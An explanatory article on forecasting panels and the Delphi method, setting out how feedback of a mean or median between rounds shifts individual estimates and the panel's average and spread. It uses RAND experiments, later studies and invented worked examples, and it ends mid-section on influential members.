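# How Sharing Aggregate Forecasts Between Rounds Changes a Panel's Estimates

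## What panels are shown between rounds, and what can change

A forecasting panel is a group of people who each estimate the same thing, such as a date, a quantity or the probability of an event. Many panels answer more than once, and each time everyone answers is called a round. Between rounds, the organisers usually give members feedback about the answers so far and let them revise their own. This feedback is often little more than the aggregate, a single number that summarises the panel's estimates, usually the mean or the median. Members who see the aggregate may move their estimates towards it, which can leave the panel closer to the truth, further from it, or simply in closer agreement.

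### The Delphi method

The best-known version of this practice is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described a series of questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback". Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. In the original brief, quoted by Skulmoski (2007), the experts took the point of view of a Soviet planner. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart. According to Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, the largest answer was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about 3 times the smallest in the last. The exercise showed that experts can converge, but nobody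 could check whether their estimates were close to the true figure.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the procedure. First, members answer by questionnaire, and nobody learns who gave which answer. Second, the organisers run several rounds and control what members are shown between them, usually a statistical summary. Third, the group's answer is a statistic, so members don't have to agree. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright) describes the same procedure but counts the repeated rounds separately, making four features.

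The designers chose this because they distrusted meetings. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, complained that the person who talks most tends to sway the group, although talking a lot has no significant connection with competence. He also complained that much of the discussion is irrelevant or redundant, which he called noise, and that groups press their members to compromise. Anonymity was meant to counter the dominant talker, and controlled feedback to reduce noise. The statistical answer was meant to ease the pressure to conform, since a wide range of opinion at the end counts as a normal result. Helmer's further reason, repeated in Gordon and Helmer (1964), *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, was that people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public.

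Systematic tests of the Delphi method came well after the method itself. Dalkey (1969) describes one in *The Delphi Method*. Two groups of five graduate students answered twenty almanac-type questions, with each group answering ten by structured discussion and ten by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion consensus on 7, a difference that Dalkey conceded was not statistically significant on its own. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), also at RAND, concluded from the wider body of work that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

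In a worked example from Brown, a panel of specialists estimates the world's population in the year 2000. After round one, the organisers return the median and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. In round two, members revise their estimates if they wish and give their reasons, such as better birth control for a low figure or medical advances for a high one. In round three, they see the new median and range with a summary of the reasons, and they criticise the arguments they find unconvincing. In round four, they also see those criticisms, and the median of the final answers becomes the panel's answer.

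There is less agreement about how many rounds to run. Rowe and Wright advise stopping once the answers are stable, even if they are still far apart, and warn against adding rounds to force a consensus. *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an OTexts textbook, instead recommends repeating rounds until the variability of the answers has fallen to a satisfactory level. An organiser who strictly follows the second rule can always report that the panel converged, because the rounds continue until it does.

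### What the organisers can show

The simplest feedback is a single number, and the choice of number can greatly change a member's impression of the panel. If three members answer 0.1%, 1% and 20%, for example, the mean is about 7% and the median is 1%.

Quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, add some sense of how much people disagree. RAND's experimenters returned them with the median as their basic feedback. A histogram or an anonymous list of every answer gives more detail and can show two clusters with nobody in between, which a median and quartiles may hide. Quartiles, histograms and lists are all distribution-only feedback, as long as the organisers pass on no reasons and allow no discussion.

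Reasons, which many authors call rationales, are the written arguments that members give for their estimates. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes the classical procedure, in which the organisers invite members whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. This gives dissenters extra work, and presumably some avoid it by moving inside the range. Rowe and Wright would rather collect reasons from everyone, partly because people with similar forecasts may have different reasons for them.

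An early example of the fuller kind comes from Gordon and Helmer, who asked a panel when chemical control of hereditary defects would become feasible. On the last questionnaire, they printed the majority view (by 2000) and the minority view (later or never, because it would require intervention in the embryo). Members then estimated the years by which the probability would reach 50% and 90%.

For a question that asks directly for a probability, a short feedback sheet might look like this (the figures are invented):

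> **Question:** What is the probability that a crew lands on Mars before 2040?
>
> **Round one, 15 answers:** lower quartile 5%, median 12%, upper quartile 30%
>
> **Your answer:** 3%
>
> **A reason for a higher answer:** several organisations are already building large enough rockets.
>
> **A reason for a lower answer:** no crew has yet lived for months beyond Earth's orbit.
>
> **Your answer in round two:** ____

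Without the two reasons, this would be distribution-only feedback. A member at 3% would learn that most of the panel is higher, but could not tell whether the others know something or are guessing. Gordon and Helmer called the effect of such feedback a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than a face-to-face majority exerts. Rowe and Wright are more worried, and suspect that statistics alone may bring back the pressures Delphi was supposed to remove.

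### What can change between rounds

Individual revision is the change in one person's answer. A convenient measure is the revision weight, the share of the distance between a member's first estimate and the aggregate shown that the member then moves:

revision weight = (second answer − first answer) / (aggregate shown − first answer)

If the member at 3% sees the median of 12% and moves to 6%, the revision weight is 3/9, or about 0.33. A weight of 0 means the member kept their original estimate, and 1 means they adopted the aggregate.

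Panelists may revise their estimates after feedback for reasons other than the feedback. Dalkey listed three possible causes of convergence that he could not yet separate: social pressure, information from the other members, and thinking about the problem again. In one RAND experiment, a control group of 11 people answered twenty questions twice with no feedback. On all but two questions, he wrote in 1967, they converged about as much as the group that received feedback, and their second answers were as accurate. Brown, summarising what appears to be the same experiment, reported a sharper consensus in the feedback group but also found no advantage in accuracy. Studies without a repeat-only control, in which people answer again without seeing anything about others' answers, cannot show how much of a change came from the feedback.

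The other outcomes concern the panel as a whole, and a small invented example helps to distinguish them. Five people estimate the probability that a dropped drawing pin lands point up. The experimenter later drops the pin thousands of times and finds that the true figure is 45%. The table gives the panel's first answers and three ways the second round might go.

| | Answers (%) | Mean | Range | Individual error | Panel error |
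|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 | 17 | 15 |
| Round two, case A | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Round two, case B | 2, 12, 22, 32, 42 | 22 | 40 | 23 | 23 |
| Round two, case C | 5, 10, 30, 50, 55 | 30 | 50 | 21 | 15 |

In case A, everyone moves halfway to the mean. This produces convergence, a fall in the spread of the estimates (how far they lie from one another), and leaves the mean unchanged. The table measures spread by the full range for simplicity, but researchers more often use the variance or the interquartile range.

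In case B, every panellist's estimate drops by eight percentage points. The estimates are as far apart as before, but the mean falls from 30% to 22%. The panel already leaned towards "unlikely", with a mean below 50%, so this is group polarisation, a shift of the group's average further in the direction it already leaned. The shift makes this panel less accurate, but it would have brought the mean closer to the truth if the true figure had been 10%, so polarisation is not necessarily an error.

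In case C, the two lower members lower their estimates and the two higher members raise theirs. This is separation of camps, in which two subgroups move further apart. People often call this polarisation too, which causes a lot of confusion because here the panel's average doesn't change. An organiser who published only the mean would report 30% for both case A and case C.

The last two columns give two measures of error. Individual error is the average distance of the members' own estimates from the truth, and panel error is the distance of the aggregate from the truth. When the aggregate is the mean, panel error can never exceed individual error, because estimates that are too high and too low partly cancel out. Dalkey treated this as close to a tautology. In Case A, the members improved on average, from 17 points off to 15, but the panel's answer is exactly as wrong as it was. Anyone who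 moves a poor estimate towards a better average becomes more accurate without adding information to the panel. Dalkey attributed much of the individual improvement in RAND's experiments to such movement, and he noted that convergence would be unwelcome if it led away from the correct answer.

A panel's median can stay the same even when its members change their estimates. Gordon and Helmer asked experts in June 1963, and again in January 1964, for the probability of another major war within ten years. The median was 10% both times. But among the members who answered both times, nobody raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original value. Gordon and Helmer thought that events in those seven months had made people more hopeful, so the news, rather than feedback, may have caused the reductions.

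### Log-odds and small probabilities

Percentage points are a poor ruler for rare events. A rise from 0.1% to 1% makes an event ten times as likely, whereas a rise from 50% to 50.9% hardly alters anything, yet both are moves of 0.9 points. Log-odds correct for this. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

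log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1% have log-odds of about −2.2, −4.6 and −6.9. Each tenfold cut in a small probability therefore lowers the log-odds by a little over 2. Moving from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3, while moving from 50% to 50.9%, which is also a rise of 0.9 percentage points, raises them by 0.04.

Dalkey encountered a similar problem with quantities at RAND, where answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Their distribution suggested that people were thinking in ratios as much as in exact amounts, so he analysed most of his data on a logarithmic scale. For small probabilities, log-odds are almost the same as the logarithm of the probability, because p/(1 − p) is then nearly equal to p.

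The choice of scale can change a finding. Suppose that a member at 0.1% sees an aggregate of 10% and moves to 1%. In percentage points the revision weight is 0.09, and the member looks stubborn. In log-odds it is 0.49, which means the member moved about halfway to the aggregate. In Case B in the table, the range stays at 40 percentage points but grows from 2.2 to 3.6 in log-odds, because the lowest member's drop from 10% to 2% is much larger on that scale than the highest member's drop from 50% to 42%.

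Log-odds also have drawbacks. An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so analysts must drop it or replace it with a small nonzero probability. The scale also gives a lot of weight to the difference between 0.01% and 0.1%, which may be little better than guesswork. Log-odds are useful for analysing answers, but not necessarily for collecting them. Rowe and Wright note that people who estimate odds directly tend to give more extreme answers than people who estimate probabilities.

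### The open questions

How far does a typical member move after seeing the panel's answer, and does the average change too or only the spread? If accuracy improves, does the improvement appear in members' own estimates or in the panel's answer? Psychologists have long studied how discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leaned. It is less clear whether just seeing other people's positions has the same effect, or whether written reasons have any effect that a histogram does not. These questions are harder to answer for panels on catastrophic AI risk, because members' initial estimates may differ by several powers of ten and there is no outcome to check them against. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from panels on other subjects, and it is uncertain how much of it applies.

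## How an individual revises after seeing the panel's answer

The simplest model of revision is a weighted average. A member has an old estimate, sees the panel's aggregate, and moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (aggregate shown − old estimate)

Suppose a member puts the chance of a drought next summer at 10%, the panel's median is 30%, and the revision weight w is 0.4. The gap is 20 percentage points, so the member moves 8 points toward the median and answers 18%. A member who started at 60% with the same weight would move down 12 points, to 48%.

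If the median stays at 30% and the weight at 0.4, the first member will answer about 23% in the next round and 26% in the one after. The gap shrinks by two-fifths each time, so a panel that behaved this way would reach near-total agreement after enough rounds. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, trace models of this kind back to a theory French published in 1956. In French's theory, people adopt the average of their own opinion and the opinions of those they deal with, and well-connected groups always reach consensus. Delphi's designers expected some panels to finish far apart, which suggests that a constant weight is too simple.

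The size of the revision also depends on the scale. With a weight of 0.5, a member at 1% who sees an aggregate of 10% moves to 5.5% if the weight is applied to percentages, but only to about 3.2% if it is applied to log-odds.

### Members who do not move

Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. Suppose ten members all start at 10% and see a median of 30%. Six keep their answer and four switch to 30%. Their new answers average 18%, exactly as the model predicts for w = 0.4, but nobody has answered 18%. The share of members who moved and how far they moved are more informative than the average weight. Here the average weight is 0.4 × 1, and it would be the same if eight of the ten had moved halfway (0.8 × 0.5).

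The RAND experiments that Dalkey reported in 1969 give some evidence on how individuals revise. The team ran 11 experiments on paid university students, mostly in groups of 11 to 30. In each round, the students gave nearly 5,000 answers in total to about 300 questions. A typical question asked how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After the first round, the students usually saw the group's median and quartiles and then answered again.

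Dalkey called the students who kept their answer to a question "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". The holdouts tended to be close to the median. The chance that a student would change rose almost linearly with distance from the median, up to about two quartile-widths away (one quartile-width is the gap between the median and the quartile on the student's side). Beyond that the pattern became erratic, partly because few students were so far out.

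If the chance of revising depends on a member's distance from the median, so does the average weight placed on the median. Suppose that members one quartile-width away have a 30% chance of revising, members two quartile-widths away have a 60% chance, and everyone who revises moves halfway to the median. The average weight is then 0.15 for the nearer members and 0.30 for the farther ones, even though everyone who revises follows the same rule. The farther members move four times as far on average, although they are only twice as far away.

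The students aimed for the quartiles as well as the median. Far more of them jumped straight to the nearest quartile than Dalkey would have expected from simple movement towards the median. In a panel with a median of 12% and an upper quartile of 30%, a member who drops from 60% to 30% has a revision weight of about 0.63, but may have been aiming only for the upper quartile. Dalkey proposed telling each student only their own percentile, so that they would know they were unusually high or low without knowing which number to copy.

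### The pull of the true answer

Dalkey also compared the size of each change with how far the student's first answer was from the group median and from the truth, measuring both distances on a logarithmic scale. Distance from the median mattered much more, but among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more on average. He described this as a strong "pull of the median" and a weak pull of the true answer.

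Among students equally far from the group median, those further from the true answer were more likely to make large changes, even though they didn't know the true answer. In an invented example, the true answer is 100, the group median is 50, and two students have answered 25 and 100. Both are a factor of two from the median, but the student who answered 25 is more likely to make a large change. The student who answered 100 may have relied on relevant knowledge and may therefore be less willing to change. Dalkey found that holdouts tended to have more accurate first answers than swingers. He suggested that the group still had some unused information after round one and that the second round somehow led the group to use it, though he admitted that he could not explain how from his data.

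Dalkey's pattern could arise if well-informed students kept their answers and poorly informed ones only followed the median. It could also arise if the second round brought out information students hadn't used, in which case some would have improved their answers by thinking again. His plots don't show which happened, and both may have.

### Responses to a bare average

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer fitted the revision-weight model to data from an experiment that Lorenz and colleagues published in 2011. In 12 sessions of 12 people, 144 participants answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times each. Between rounds they saw nothing, the mean of the previous answers, or everyone's answers, depending on the question and session. For each question, 48 people saw only the mean, which gave about 192 revisions per question.

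Mavrodiev and colleagues plotted each change against the person's previous distance from the mean and fitted a straight line for each question, whose slope is an average revision weight. The six slopes were 0.27, 0.40, 0.46, 0.60, 0.83 and 0.97, all significantly different from zero. People closed about a quarter of the gap on one question and nearly all of it on another, so a single typical weight would be a poor summary even of this one experiment.

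The authors concluded that a linear rule was enough to describe the response, and that differences between people play no role after their first guesses. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a line with a slope of 0.5 fits both a group in which everyone moves halfway to the mean and a group in which half the people ignore the mean and the other half adopt it. On at least three of the questions, the scatter around the line also varied with distance from the mean, as one would expect if people gave the mean different weights.

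The slopes have another problem. The first guesses were heavily skewed, with most low and a few extremely high, and the authors analysed them in their original units, so people with enormous guesses have a large effect on the fitted line. The authors acknowledge that a few outliers strongly influenced the line's constant term, and I expect these outliers also affected the slopes to some extent.

A constant slope is also hard to reconcile with RAND's finding that people further from the median were more likely to move. But the RAND students saw a median and quartiles, whereas these participants saw a mean, and Dalkey worked in logarithms. In both studies, people further from the group's answer usually made larger changes, but the results do not establish whether they closed a larger share of the gap.

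### Who changes

Distance from the panel's answer is only one possible influence on how a member revises. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, urged researchers to spend less effort comparing whole techniques and more on the processes that produce the results. For revision, that means studying which members change their estimates and whether those are the members who should.

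In the RAND data, less accurate students changed their answers more often. This partly supports the theory that experts are confident in their knowledge and keep their answers, while less knowledgeable members feel unsure and move towards them. But confidence was an unreliable sign of knowledge. Its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another, and the students who rated themselves most competent were not, as a subgroup, more accurate than everyone else. Women changed their answers more often than men at any given distance from the median, although the difference was much less noticeable among students with high scores on an intelligence test.

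A larger and more recent experiment found no clear link between confidence and revision. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level from 50% to 100%. They could then revise after seeing 6 to 18 other people's answers and reasons. These answers came from 30 people who had taken part earlier, and the experimenters always chose them so that two-thirds disagreed with the participant.

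More confident participants were only slightly less likely to change their answer, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Scores on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were a better predictor. Each extra point was associated with roughly 3% higher odds of changing (p = 0.007). This may not hold for panels that see only statistics, because an open-minded person has more to consider when other members give reasons.

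Members may also have a stake in the answer. In a Delphi exercise on farming and forestry policy, which returned both numbers and arguments, panellists who represented interest groups stuck to their opinions more than others did. Panellists who responded to the arguments in extreme terms also tended to persist. The RAND students, by contrast, were more likely to revise the further they were from the median. A student whose estimate of the number of telephones in Africa is far from the median is probably just guessing badly, but a lobbyist may have held an outlying position for years.

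### False feedback

It is hard to tell whether members who move towards a true median are learning from others who may know something they don't, or conforming because they dislike being the odd one out. Psychologists call these two influences informational and normative pressure. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright argue that both remain in Delphi panels despite the anonymity, and that members may treat a panellist's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

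Organisers can investigate why members revise their estimates by showing them a false panel result. If members move towards the made-up numbers, that movement can't come from other members' knowledge.

In the 1970s, the organisers of one Delphi exercise gave false feedback to a university class, apparently of 21 people. The participants rated nine goals for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale, over four rounds, and normally saw a histogram and the mean after each round. After round one, the organisers altered the histogram only for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low, so that its mean was well below the true one. They chose this goal because the class seemed to agree about it, and they gave no written comments with the false histogram.

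In round two, some participants moved their ratings towards the false mean. The organisers concluded that this was the main response, although participants could also have ignored the false mean or rated the goal higher to raise the group's average. The class then saw its real round-two ratings, and by round three the distribution looked much as it had at the start. The average rating remained slightly lower, at 5.9 in round four compared with about 6.1 in round one.

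The round-two histogram was genuine, and it showed a group closer to the participants' original views than the false one had. Their return toward those views was therefore partly another response to feedback, and it doesn't show that they recovered their independence. Because the study altered only one goal and had no comparison group, the lasting drop of 0.3 points could have happened without the false histogram.

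A dissertation experiment from 1977 had a stronger design. Two groups of 30 US Air Force officers, all studying for a business degree, judged 30 factual statements. One group received false statistics on 15 of the statements and the other group received them on the other 15, so each group served as a comparison for the other. The false statistics were highly effective at moving answers to the value the experimenter wanted, and became more effective with further rounds. Results were similar when other officers judged questions of value. Organisers therefore cannot count on answers drifting back as they did in the transport exercise, at least if the false feedback continues.

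The feedback in Bolger and colleagues' experiment was somewhere between true and false, because the answers were real but the researchers arranged the opposing majority. Participants in nominal groups of 10 changed their answers less often than those in groups of 7, and the rate rose again for groups of 13 to 19. The researchers had not predicted this U-shape, and it is hard to explain as either learning or conformity. If people simply gave way to numbers, one might expect more changes as the number of opponents rose from 4 to 12.

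Experiments with false feedback show that people revise toward a reported median even when there is no knowledge behind it. They don't fully separate the two motives, because a member who trusts the panel has a good reason to follow its median and no way of knowing that the median is fake.

The evidence on why people revise is more indirect. In the transport exercise, the participants who conformed most to the majority were less satisfied with the process and reported more difficulty giving and taking ideas through the feedback. They seem to have conformed more because they felt pressured than because they were persuaded, although the organisers tested many such correlations on a small class. The officers who received false statistics became less confident overall, which suggests that they took the numbers as evidence against their own judgement.

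People also revise in response to plain information. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added a relevant fact to the usual median and quartiles, and members changed more of their answers. A new fact gives people a reason to revise other than agreeing with the majority. Most revision after ordinary feedback probably comes from both motives, and members may not know how much each contributed.

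### Other reasons for a changed answer

Some members would have changed their minds without any feedback. When participants in three Delphi surveys explained why they had changed their scores, the most common reason was "time to reflect", at 23%. Another 21% of the reasons involved considering someone else's point of view, and about two-thirds of those came from seeing other participants' scores. These are self-reports, and members may prefer to say that they reflected than that they followed the crowd. Still, they suggest that reflection is a serious alternative to feedback as an explanation for the changes.

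Regression to the mean is less obvious. Any estimate contains some luck, and the people with the most extreme first answers will include many who happened to guess unusually high or low that day. When they answer again, they will tend to land closer to the middle, even if they have learned nothing. Suppose that people's first and second answers have a correlation of r, and that the panel's mean and spread do not change. The expected second answer is then:

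expected second answer = mean + r × (first answer − mean)

If members answer twice without seeing the panel's mean, an analyst who fits the revision-weight model with the mean as the aggregate will find a weight of 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two rounds of answers. With a correlation of 0.9, members appear to move a tenth of the way to the mean. Other members move outwards by chance, so the spread stays the same and the panel does not converge. But an analyst who looks only at the members with extreme answers will see what looks like social influence.

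Dropout can change the panel's answer even when no member revises their estimate. If three members answer 10%, 20% and 60%, their mean is 30%, but it falls to 15% if the member at 60% leaves. Comparing only the members who answered both times removes this error, but those who stay may be more willing to compromise than those who left.

News matters more when rounds are weeks or months apart, as it may have in Gordon and Helmer's forecasts of war. It was largely absent from RAND's student experiments because the organisers introduced no outside information during the sessions.

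Finally, the form can affect how much people revise their answers. Some organisers print each member's earlier answer on the new form, or fill it in for them. Bolger and colleagues, for example, showed participants their original answer and reason before inviting them to revise. Showing members their earlier answer makes it easy to keep and probably lowers the revision weight. If the form is blank, members who have forgotten their earlier answer must produce a new one, and the difference may look like a deliberate revision. Members who remember it may repeat it out of habit. Dalkey considered asking people the same question twice to see whether their judgements were stable, but worried that memory could make them look more stable than they were.

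### What a repeat-only control adds

A repeat-only control deals with many of these problems if the organisers assign members to it at random and give both groups the same form and the same delay between rounds.

Here is an invented example. The panel's median is 30%, and the organisers look at members whose first answers averaged 10%.

| Group | Average first answer | Average second answer | Change | Apparent revision weight |
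|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown the median | 10% | 16% | +6 points | 0.3 |
| Repeat-only control | 10% | 12% | +2 points | 0.1 |
| Difference | | | +4 points | 0.2 |

Members who saw the median moved 30% of the way to it, and members who saw nothing moved a third as far. Second thoughts, regression to the mean and any news should affect both groups about equally, so the best estimate of the effect of feedback is the difference of 4 points, or a weight of 0.2. Without the second row, the organisers would attribute the full 30% to feedback.

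If feedback makes dissenters more likely to leave, the feedback and control groups are no longer comparable, and subtracting one group's movement from the other's doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Pre-filled forms affect both groups, but they may also weaken the response to feedback, so the result applies only to panels that use similar forms. The subtraction measures how much of the movement came from feedback, but it can't distinguish learning from conformity.

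A group's estimates can change considerably without feedback. In one experiment that Dalkey reported in 1969, a group answered 20 questions twice, 24 hours apart, with no feedback in between, and its median changed on 18 of them. In a parallel group that saw the median and quartiles, the median changed on only 13. In another experiment, with a gap of half an hour, the median of a group without feedback changed on 11 of 20 questions. The number of changed medians is a crude measure, since one or two people near the middle can shift a median, and it is a poor guide to how far the typical member moved. But an organiser who had run only the feedback group would probably have attributed all 13 changes to the feedback.

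The experiment behind Mavrodiev and colleagues' slopes included a condition in which people saw nothing between rounds. Their scatter plots for that condition show no particular relation between a person's distance from the mean and their next change, which is some evidence that regression to the mean did not produce the whole effect. However, they gave no slope for it because, they reasoned, people could not respond to a mean they had not seen. Regression to the mean can produce a slope even without such a response. The figures of 0.27 to 0.97 are therefore best read as the total movement towards the mean, of which feedback caused an unknown but probably large part.

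## How the panel's average and spread move

When every member moves towards the panel's mean by the same weight, as in case A of the drawing-pin example, the mean doesn't change. The upward and downward moves cancel because the distances below a mean add up to the same total as the distances above it. A revision weight of w multiplies each member's distance from the mean, and so the standard deviation, by (1 − w). It multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, by (1 − w)². A weight of 0.3 cuts the standard deviation by 30% and the variance by 51%.

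A weight of about 0.3 is realistic for people who see an average. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put people into online groups of 40, showed each person the mean answer of the members they were connected to, and let them revise twice. In more than 80% of the revisions, people kept their answer or moved toward the mean without passing it. On average, these people closed 37% of the gap at the first revision and 26% at the second. The rest moved away from the mean or went past it.

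### A skewed panel

Suppose seven people estimate the probability that a dormant volcano will erupt within ten years, and their answers are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 20 and 50%. The median is 3%, but the two highest answers pull the mean up to 11.4%, above five of the seven estimates. Estimates for unlikely events can easily be skewed this way, because they can't fall below 0% but can rise far above the median.

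The table shows what happens if members who revise always use a weight of 0.3.

| | Answers (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 20, 50 | 3 | 11.4 |
| Everyone moves towards the mean | 3.5, 3.8, 4.1, 5.5, 6.9, 17.4, 38.4 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Everyone moves towards the median | 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 3, 4.4, 14.9, 35.9 | 3 | 8.9 |
| Only the five lowest move towards the mean | 3.5, 3.8, 4.1, 5.5, 6.9, 20, 50 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
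| Only the two highest move towards the mean | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 17.4, 38.4 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Everyone moves towards the mean in log-odds | 0.4, 1.3, 2.1, 4.5, 6.4, 17.0, 35.1 | 4.5 | 9.6 |

When the organisers show the mean and everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward it, the mean stays the same but the median rises from 3% to 5.5%. When they show the median instead, the median stays the same but the mean falls from 11.4% to 8.9%. Although neither panel has heard an argument or learned anything new about volcanoes, an organiser who shows the mean and publishes the median would report that the panel had become more worried about the volcano, and one who does the reverse would report that it had become less worried.

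The fall to 8.9% would also count as group polarisation, although nobody has become more extreme relative to the group. It happened because the high members started further from the median than the low members did.

### Members who hold firm

The mean can also move when members see the mean itself, provided that some of them revise more than others. Write x for a member's first estimate, w for that member's revision weight and m for the panel's mean. The member's second estimate is x + w(m − x). Averaging this over the whole panel gives:

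new mean = m − average of w(x − m)

The last term is the covariance between the members' weights and their estimates. It is positive if people with high estimates tend to revise more than others, and negative if they tend to revise less. So:

change in the mean = −covariance(weight, estimate)

If the people with high estimates keep them, the covariance is negative and the mean rises. In the volcano panel, when only the five lowest members revise, the covariance is −2.0 and the mean rises from 11.4% to 13.4%. When only the two highest revise, the covariance is +2.0 and the mean falls to 9.3%, which again looks like group polarisation.

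A stubborn member matters more the further they are from the mean. If everyone except the member at 50% moves 30% of the way, the mean rises to 13.0%. If only the member at 5% holds firm, the mean falls to 11.1%, a change few organisers would notice.

The same algebra works for any aggregate the organisers might show:

change in the mean = average weight × (aggregate shown − mean) − covariance(weight, estimate)

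The first term comes from the choice of statistic and the second from some panelists being more stubborn than others. When everyone moves 30% of the way towards the median of 3%, the covariance is zero and the first term is 0.3 × (3 − 11.4), or about −2.5 points. In practice, both terms usually affect the average and may cancel or reinforce each other. You can't tell from the published averages alone how much each contributed.

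Stubbornness also has more effect over several rounds. Suppose the member at 50% never moves, and in each round the other six move 30% of the way to the latest mean. The mean reaches 16.1% after three revisions (the number in a four-round Delphi) and 25% after ten. With unlimited rounds, the whole panel would converge on 50%. A holdout this far from the rest of the panel was unusual among RAND's students, but is more likely on a panel that includes interest groups.

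Showing members the median and publishing it too is a simple protection against most of this. If members move toward the median but not past it, the median of a panel with an odd number of members stays exactly where it was, whatever weights people use. With an even number, it can shift a little because it is the average of the two middle answers. However, the median may hide large movements among the other members.

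This also makes changes in the median more informative. In one RAND group that saw the median, it still changed on most questions. Movement towards the median can't easily explain that, so some of those students must have crossed it.

### The same panel in log-odds

So far, the volcano panel's members have moved 30% of the way to the mean in percentage points, which produces oddly large relative changes in very low estimates. The member at 0.1% moves to 3.5%, a 35-fold increase, after seeing only the panel's mean of 11.4%. If the members instead move 30% of the way in log-odds, this member moves only to 0.43%, and the median rises to 4.5% instead of 5.5%.

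The mean now falls from 11.4% to 9.6%, even though every member has moved towards it by the same weight. Equal weights leave the mean unchanged only if it is calculated on the same scale on which members move. Here the feedback sheet shows the mean probability, but members move in log-odds. Their average log-odds correspond to a probability of 2.9%, so moving towards 11.4% raises that average to the equivalent of 4.4%.

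Depending on the scale used for averaging, the same answers can give an average that falls from 11.4% to 9.6% or one that rises from 2.9% to 4.4%, and both calculations are correct. Showing and publishing the median also avoids this problem, because the middle answer is the same on both scales.

### Skew over many rounds

A constant weight can't explain why many panels stay divided. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, allowed for lasting disagreement by giving each simulated member two pulls, one towards the panel's current mean and one back towards the member's own first answer:

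rate of change = α × (current mean − current answer) + β × (first answer − current answer) + noise

Here α is the strength of social influence and β the strength of individual conviction. If we ignore the small random noise, each member settles α/(α + β) of the way from their first answer to the mean. With α = 3 and β = 7, that is 30% of the way. Members of the volcano panel moved the same fraction after one round, but here it is where members finish.

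The simulations used 100 members whose first answers followed a log-normal distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones. The arithmetic mean stayed roughly constant and the spread shrank, but the geometric mean always rose. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back, and for a log-normal distribution it equals the median. Mavrodiev and colleagues attributed the rise to the skew, since most members start below the arithmetic mean and so more move up than down.

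That explains the median, but the geometric mean would rise in a symmetrical panel too. It depends on proportional changes, and a move of two points is a much larger proportional change for someone at 4% than for someone at 40%, so low forecasters moving up affect it more than high forecasters moving down. In the volcano panel, moving everyone 30% of the way to the mean raises the geometric mean from 2.6% to 7.5%.

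Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, later solved the model algebraically. A larger initial spread makes the geometric mean drift further, and in the long run the spread falls to (β/(α + β))² of its initial value, which is the (1 − w)² rule again. They meant this formula to describe the variance of the logarithms, but their approximation works well only when members start fairly close to the mean. In the volcano panel, the variance of the percentages falls to 49% of its initial value, matching the formula, while the variance of their logarithms falls to about 18%. Convergence therefore appears much greater on a logarithmic scale.

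The upward drift does not depend on the true probability. A rise in the median from 3% to 5.5% would make it more accurate if the volcano's true probability were 8%, and less accurate if it were 2%. If the true probability were 4%, the median would go from 1 percentage point too low to 1.5 points too high. Mavrodiev and colleagues found all three patterns in their simulations, and concluded that it makes little sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad without knowing the panel's starting conditions.

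The model was meant to explain an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than people's own first answers in only 21.3% of cases, compared with 77.1% for the geometric mean. Whether or not the model is right, the arithmetic mean was a poor number to show participants.

### Influential members

Another way to describe a panel's second answer is as a weighted average of its first answers, in which some members count for more than others. When members see the mean, each person's share of the new mean is:

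influence = (1 + average weight − own weight) / number of members

If all seven members of the volcano panel revise equally, each member's first estimate makes up one-seventh, or 14.3%, of the new average. If only the five lowest revise, giving the first-round average a weight of 0.3, their shares fall to 13.1% each and the two holdouts' shares rise to 17.3% each. The holdouts gain influence without saying anything, because the others' new estimates include part of theirs while their own stay the same.

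Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, studied a simple version of unequal influence with one dominant member:

panel's answer = ω × (dominant member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all first estimates)

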